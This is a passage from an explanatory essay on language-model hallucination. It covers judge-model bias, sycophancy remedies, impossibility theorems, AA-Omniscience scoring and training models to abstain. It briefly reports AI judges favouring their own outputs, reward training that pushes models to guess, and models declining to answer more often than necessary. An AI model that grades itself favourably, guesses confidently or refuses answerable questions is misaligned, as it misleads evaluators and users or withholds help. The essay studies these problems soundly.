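Many of these studies use a language model to judge which answers are wrong, and that model can have its own biases. For example, it may favor the first answer, longer answers, or text it generated itself.

If a judge correctly identifies a share $s$ of the hallucinations and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the sound claims, then a true hallucination rate $r$ appears as

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\,s + (1-r)\,a$$

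A judge that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims would report a true hallucination rate of 30% as 30.5%. If the judge catches only 80% of the hallucinations in its own writing, it would report the same true rate as 27.5%, and its own model would move up the ranking.

A judge's errors can also create a false gap between languages. Suppose the true hallucination rate is 10% in both English and Icelandic, and the judge catches 90% of hallucinated claims in each, but it wrongly flags 5% of sound claims in English and 15% in Icelandic. The measured rates would be 13.5% and 22.5%. A comparison between groups or languages therefore needs human checks of the judge in each one, as well as good average accuracy.

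Obscure subjects pose a similar problem. SAFE, an earlier automatic judge, reads only the short extracts that a search engine returns, according to Fan and colleagues. It may reject a true claim because the supporting passage is not in the extract, and they expect this to happen more with niche subjects. Such a judge would exaggerate the gap in coverage that a researcher wants to measure. SAFE agreed with human annotators on whether sources supported the claims 81.8% of the time, and a search-enabled OpenAI model agreed with them 84.9% of the time. HalluHard's own judge agreed with them somewhat more often than either.

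Self-preference could affect some of the results above, though probably not their main conclusions. Claude Opus 5 graded every answer in *NaijaFacts*, including its own, but came second to GPT-5.6 in the Nigerian languages. Most answers were also short figures, which leave little room for a judge's preferences to affect the grade. HalluHard's judge is based on GPT-5-mini, so favouritism should have helped OpenAI's models, yet Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate with search.

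The order and length of answers matter most when a judge compares whole answers. Researchers can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that flip. HalluHard avoids such comparisons by checking one claim at a time, but the order of the evidence might still influence the judge, as it influences other models. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk of self-preference, unless the two models learned similar habits from similar data.

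### Remedies that trade one error for another

Telling a model not to be sycophantic is easy, but it can make the model too cautious. Liu and colleagues added an instruction not to accommodate the user's view unless it was true, and defined the three permitted replies. The table gives the results for three of the six settings when the user's opinion was false.

| Setting | Correct: before / after | Wrong: before / after | Uncertain: before / after |
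|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 56.1% / 63.3% | 41.4% / 33.5% | 2.5% / 3.2% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning on | 54.8% / 51.6% | 26.9% / 22.8% | 18.3% / 25.6% |
| Doubao, reasoning off | 42.1% / 37.8% | 21.6% / 12.3% | 36.3% / 50.0% |

Qwen's wrong answers were mostly replaced by correct ones. Doubao's fell by almost half, but so many of its replies became uncertain that it also gave fewer correct answers. When the user's opinion was true, the instruction lowered accuracy in all six settings, by 10.2 points for Doubao without reasoning. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how serious a false answer is. A developer could at least state this with a confidence target of the kind that Kalai and colleagues propose.

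The medical warning may carry the same kind of risk, but this has not been tested. Every case that Omar and colleagues used contained a made-up detail, so the experiment could not show whether the warning also made models doubt rare but real diseases.

Additional reasoning also has mixed effects. When a user stated a false opinion, more reasoning made all three Chinese models less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more likely to switch from an uncertain answer to a wrong one. Reasoning may lead a model to find support for the user's opinion.

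Training on a neglected language can improve fluency without adding facts. N-ATLaS, a small model adapted with about 200,000 training examples in each of three Nigerian languages, got 6% of the Nigerian statistics right in Igbo and 12% in Hausa. Its developers' evaluation rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. More fluent answers may make the remaining errors more convincing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* found higher hallucination rates in models that support more languages, though models differ in many other ways.

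### Telling addition from multiplication

In their GPT-5 study, Omar and colleagues changed the patient's description in one experiment and planted an invented detail in another, but did not combine the two. A more direct test could build on both experiments by planting details that fit a stereotype about the patient, contradict it, or have no connection to it, and then checking which ones the model accepts.

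To include lost evidence as well, researchers could put the sentence that exposes the invention either next to the question or deep inside a long record. That gives four error rates: $e_0$ with neither problem, $e_B$ with the stereotype alone, $e_L$ with the distant evidence alone, and $e_{BL}$ with both. The two explanations predict

$$\text{adding: } e_{BL} - e_L = e_B - e_0, \qquad \text{multiplying: } \frac{e_{BL}}{e_L} = \frac{e_B}{e_0}$$

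The questions would have to be neither too easy nor too hard. In *NaijaFacts*, the combined error fell short of the sum partly because it could not exceed 100%. The researchers would also have to count abstentions separately, to distinguish a bias that makes a model answer more often from one that makes its answers worse. They would also have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's for every group of patients.

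The result would affect what developers do. If bias multiplies the errors caused by lost evidence, making the evidence easier to find would also remove much of the extra harm to people who do not fit a stereotype. If bias only adds to those errors, these people would still face the same extra errors even with a short, clear record, so developers would have to reduce the bias itself.

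## Can hallucination be eliminated?

Better training data, shorter inputs and less bias can each reduce the number of false statements a model makes. Several theorems prove that no system can answer every question correctly or produce every true statement. Although they seem to show that the number of false statements can never be zero, they do not rule out a system that avoids them by sometimes declining to answer.

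### Questions constructed to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) gave the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat a language model as a program that returns an output for every input, and the truth as a computable function $f$ that assigns one correct output to each input. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from that of $f$ on even one input.

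Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that no list can contain all the real numbers. Put the models in a list, $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, and all possible questions in another, $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ Then choose the correct answers so that

$$f(s_i) \notin \{h_1(s_i), \ldots, h_i(s_i)\}$$

The correct answer to the tenth question is one that none of the first ten models gives. Such an answer always exists, because ten models give at most ten different answers. Model 10 is therefore wrong on the tenth question and every later one. Likewise, every other model is wrong from the question that matches its place in the list onwards. One list can include every polynomial-time program, which covers real language models.

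The theorem guarantees infinitely many wrong answers, but they could all be answers to strings that no user will ever type. The function $f$ is also contrived because its values depend on the models' outputs, unlike facts such as Adam Kalai's birthday. Xu and colleagues give some more natural examples, where the task needs more computation than the model can perform. One is listing every string of a given length, because the number of strings grows exponentially with the length.

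The definition also treats "I don't know" like any other output, so a model that abstains has hallucinated unless $f$ assigns "I don't know" to that question. The theorem therefore proves that no program can answer every question correctly, but if abstaining is not counted as a false answer, it does not show that a program must give false answers.

### Valid statements and all the valid statements

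A second group of results concerns systems that generate statements instead of answering questions. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a known, possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. One of them is the true language, and an opponent reveals that language's strings one by one, in any order. After each string, the generator must produce a string it has not seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the true language.

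They proved that one method works for every such list. Among the candidates that fit all the strings so far, the generator looks for those contained in every earlier candidate that also fits, and generates from the latest one it can find. After enough examples, the true language is itself contained in every earlier candidate that still fits. Any later candidate the generator chooses must then be contained in the true language, so everything it generates is valid, and it never has to work out which language is the true one.

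This is a possibility result, but the method's output can become very narrow. Suppose, for example, that the true language is either all the whole numbers or, for some $m$, the numbers from 1 to $m$ plus all multiples of 1,000. The generator has seen the numbers from 1 to 50. It can safely produce 2,000, which belongs to every candidate, but 51 would be false if $m$ were 50. A generator that produces only multiples of 1,000 never makes a mistake, but if the true language is all the whole numbers, it leaves out 99.9% of them.

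In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that generators often cannot avoid this kind of loss. They require validity and also breadth, meaning that the generator must eventually be able to produce every string of the true language. For most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve both.

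The whole-number example shows why. Suppose we reveal 1, 2, 3 and so on until the generator has enough breadth to produce any number. If it has seen the numbers up to 50 by then, $m$ might still be 50, which would make 51 an error. We then reveal only multiples of 1,000 until it stops producing 51. After that we reveal 51, 52 and so on until it regains its breadth, and repeat the process. The generator either persists in an error or never settles.

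Two other results make this less discouraging. In the same paper, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list if it is given false strings labelled as false. Pretraining text has no such labels, but post-training can supply something like them. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei proved that a generator can stay valid in the limit while producing a positive fraction of the true language over time.

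In the example, the generator could guess one small number each time it sees a new number that is not a multiple of 1,000. If $m$ is 50, this happens at most 50 times, so it makes at most 50 mistakes. If all the whole numbers are valid, it keeps guessing forever, is always right, and covers at least about half of them. But there is never a way to tell whether it has made its last mistake, so a guarantee "in the limit" does not ensure that any particular answer is valid.

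### Answering only what can be checked

Kalai and colleagues' reply to claims of inevitability, a fixed list of answers plus a calculator, generalises. Let a model propose an answer and let a separate program, the verifier, check it. If the check fails, the system outputs "I don't know". Suppose the model is right with probability $c$, and the verifier passes a share $u$ of right answers and a share $v$ of wrong ones. Then

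$$P(\text{right}) = c\,u, \qquad P(\text{wrong}) = (1-c)\,v$$

and the system abstains the rest of the time. With $c = 0.8$, $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.05$, it gives 72 right answers and one wrong answer per 100 questions, and abstains on 27. The model alone would have given 80 right and 20 wrong. Avoiding 19 false answers costs eight correct ones.

If $v$ is zero, the system never gives a false answer, however bad the model is. This is consistent with the theorems. The system's abstentions would count as hallucinations under Xu and colleagues' definition, and the system would lack breadth under Kalavasis and colleagues' definition, so the theorems limit coverage.

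In practice, it is hard to find a verifier with $v = 0$. Arithmetic and formal proofs have one because a computer can check each step. The best automatic judges still make mistakes when they check claims about what a court decision means. HalluHard's judge disagreed with people on 12–14% of its decisions about whether a source supported a claim, even with the full text available. A verifier that compares answers with documents also accepts any falsehood the documents contain.

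### Counting wrong answers in AA-Omniscience

Most chatbots do not check each answer in this way, so their error rate depends on what they know and when they abstain. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy.

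The models answer from memory, without search or documents. The prompt asks for just the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grades each reply. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is graded partially correct and "28.0" incorrect, while a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Some answers graded incorrect are near misses, such as "1.5" when the answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library.

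With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the three measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, rather than among all the questions it answered.

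The number of wrong answers per 100 questions equals the accuracy minus the net score, or the hallucination rate times the percentage of questions the model did not get right. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. That implies 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

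The table compares it with three other models, using scores that Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October. The wrong and unanswered columns, Fable's hallucination rate, and Opus's accuracy are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Unanswered or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
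| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, but it gives only about two and a half times as many wrong answers, along with 21 more right ones. Wrong answers make up 13% of Fable's right and wrong answers combined, compared with 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon.

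Carbon also has a better-known hallucination rate of about 4%, but that is for its medium reasoning setting. The 58% accuracy is for the high setting, so the two figures should not be combined. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, includes Carbon among models with at least 45% accuracy. If that is right, the medium setting gives at most 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. Voss nevertheless presents 4.2% as the share of factual questions on which Carbon hallucinates, which makes the model look nearly twice as error-prone as it is.

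### A rate that can rise as a model improves

A model that learns more can score worse on this measure without making more mistakes. If Fable learned one more fact and correctly answered a question on which it now abstains, its accuracy would rise to 80%, and it would still give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the rate divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and that total would fall from 21 to 20.

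At the other extreme, a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by knowing little and almost always abstaining. On an older copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

This also affects the company's headline ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to the share of non-correct responses that are not hallucinations. Fable therefore gets about 7.9 + 2.1, or 10.0 points, from these two measures, and Carbon gets about 5.8 + 4.5, or 10.3. The two are roughly level given the rounding, although Fable's net score is 13 points higher. Learning that extra fact would even lower Fable's index score by a few hundredths of a point.

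Still, this index gives credit for admitting ignorance, which Kalai and colleagues complained that the main leaderboards did not do. Its weights need adjusting, but a developer can no longer maximise the score by guessing at every question.

The net score avoids these problems, but it weighs the harm of a wrong answer the same as the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, Fable scores $79 - 12k$ and Carbon $58 - 4.6k$, so Carbon does better once $k$ exceeds about 2.8. Fable is the better choice for a pub quiz. Carbon or Argon would be better for drug doses, where the penalty for a wrong answer might be far more than three points, unless Fable became more cautious when the prompt stated the penalty, which AA-Omniscience does not test.

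### What changed in a year

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues note that a program that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. They suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers in a future version, though guessing would then raise a model's expected score whenever it was more than one-third confident.

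The table lists some of the leading models since then. The figures for wrong answers were again calculated from the published scores, as were the net scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Date | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 53 | 40 | 13 |
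| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | By October 2026 | 67 | 24 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), new questions | December 2026 | 79 | 12 | 67 |

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reported that the model was one of only four out of 40 to score above zero.

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% attracted attention because the model also had the highest accuracy at the time. The rate covers only the questions the model did not get right. GPT-5.5 got 57 of every 100 questions right and gave wrong answers to about 37 of the other 43, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. Unlike most models five months earlier, it was right more often than wrong. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* mistakenly divided 86 by 57 and concluded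 that the model gave 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one.

The last row uses version 1.1 of the question set, which replaced the original in October 2026 and has 3,000 private questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis removed public questions and those that models had largely mastered, corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. Models scored two points lower on average on the new version, with a median drop of 0.6, so easier questions do not explain the rise. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 1.1 at launch with 48, and the best score on that version rose by 19 points in less than six weeks.

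Most of the difference in wrong answers between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 comes from knowledge. With Fable's accuracy and its own 81% hallucination rate, GPT-5 would have given 17 wrong answers per 100 instead of 49. With its own accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate, it would have given 35.

Google's models improved in a different way. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 53 questions per 100 and wrong on about 40, whereas Gemini 4 Argon was right on 48 and wrong on two. Wrong answers therefore fell by about 95%, while right answers fell by about five per 100 questions. Caution probably reduced right answers by more than this, because a newer model would normally answer more questions correctly, and the questions changed too. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier models cannot detect when they are likely to be wrong. Carbon later answered roughly 12 more questions per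 100 than Argon, and about 10 of those extra answers were right, so Argon may have declined to answer more often than necessary.

### Training models to abstain

Published experiments show how developers could produce such a change, though Google may have used other methods. The simplest published method is to change the reward in reinforcement learning. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values as in the net score. Across four sets of factual questions, they reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

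Even if the model judges its confidence perfectly, this reward inevitably makes it withhold some right answers. Suppose it is 30% confident on each of 40 questions. The reward trains it to abstain on all of them, which avoids 28 wrong answers but loses 12 right ones. A harsher penalty for wrong answers would also make it abstain on questions it would usually get right.

Another method leaves the decision about when to abstain until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

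$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A wrong answer loses 0.81 points if the model stated 90% confidence, but only 0.01 if it stated 10%. If the answer is right with probability $c$, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $c$, which gives $c^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Each application can then set its own threshold, so a medical service could withhold answers below 95% confidence and a quiz game could show them all. Withholding answers still leaves some questions unanswered, but the developer no longer has to settle that tradeoff during training.

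Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems, can have the opposite effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models trained this way on maths problems that have no answer because information is missing or ambiguous. The training could reduce the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%, as one would expect when only right answers earn a reward.

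When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the models recovered much of their ability to decline to answer, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to factual questions. This is better evidence for the link between rewards and guessing than a survey of leaderboards, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. The experiment does not show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from rewards.

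*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem more widely. It combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright because the answer is unknown, the question lacks essential details, the question rests on a false premise, or the information is out of date. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

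Those models are now old, and the Gemini results show that developers have since greatly improved at least one kind of abstention. But every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, and the model only has to judge whether it knows it. A model has to examine the question itself to notice that a maths problem lacks a number or that a medical case mentions a disease that does not exist. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice false premises.

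Training can also make a model decline to answer too often. Accuracy on the questions it does answer cannot show this, since a model that answered only the easiest 10% would score very well. A fair test of abstention also needs a second run in which the model must answer every question. Apart from a few lucky guesses, the questions it declined in the first run but answers correctly in the second are ones it declined unnecessarily.

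### What would count as elimination

For a fixed task, eliminating hallucination can be defined exactly. The system must answer at least a stated share of a defined set of questions, and none of its answers may be false or unsupported when judged against a named source. The minimum share rules out a system that always abstains. A bank's chatbot could come close if it matched each question to one of 200 approved answers and transferred the customer to a person when none fit. It would never invent an interest rate, but it could still match a question to the wrong answer.

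When there are too many possible questions to check them all, testing can only give an upper bound on the error rate. A system with a true error rate of $e$ has a probability of $(1-e)^n$ of making no errors on $n$ independent questions, which falls below 5% when $e$ is more than about $3/n$. Making no errors on the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a system's error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.1%. Argon, which gives about two wrong answers per 100 questions, would make about 60 errors on the full set.

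Even a 0.1% error rate would be too high for long answers. If a report contains 100 claims and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being false, about one such report in ten will contain a false claim. No test can establish a zero rate for open-ended use, because people ask about events that happened after the test, combine topics that no tester thought of, and paste in documents that contain errors. Many questions, such as why a war began, also have no agreed answer to check against.

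Eliminating hallucination in open-ended use would therefore depend on how the system works. The system could present a claim as fact only if a reliable verifier has passed it, and mark everything else as unchecked. This is already feasible for some claims. For example, software could compare every citation in a legal brief with a database of court records and remove those with no match, which would have stopped the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*. But it could not reliably detect when a brief cites a real decision for a claim that the decision does not support.
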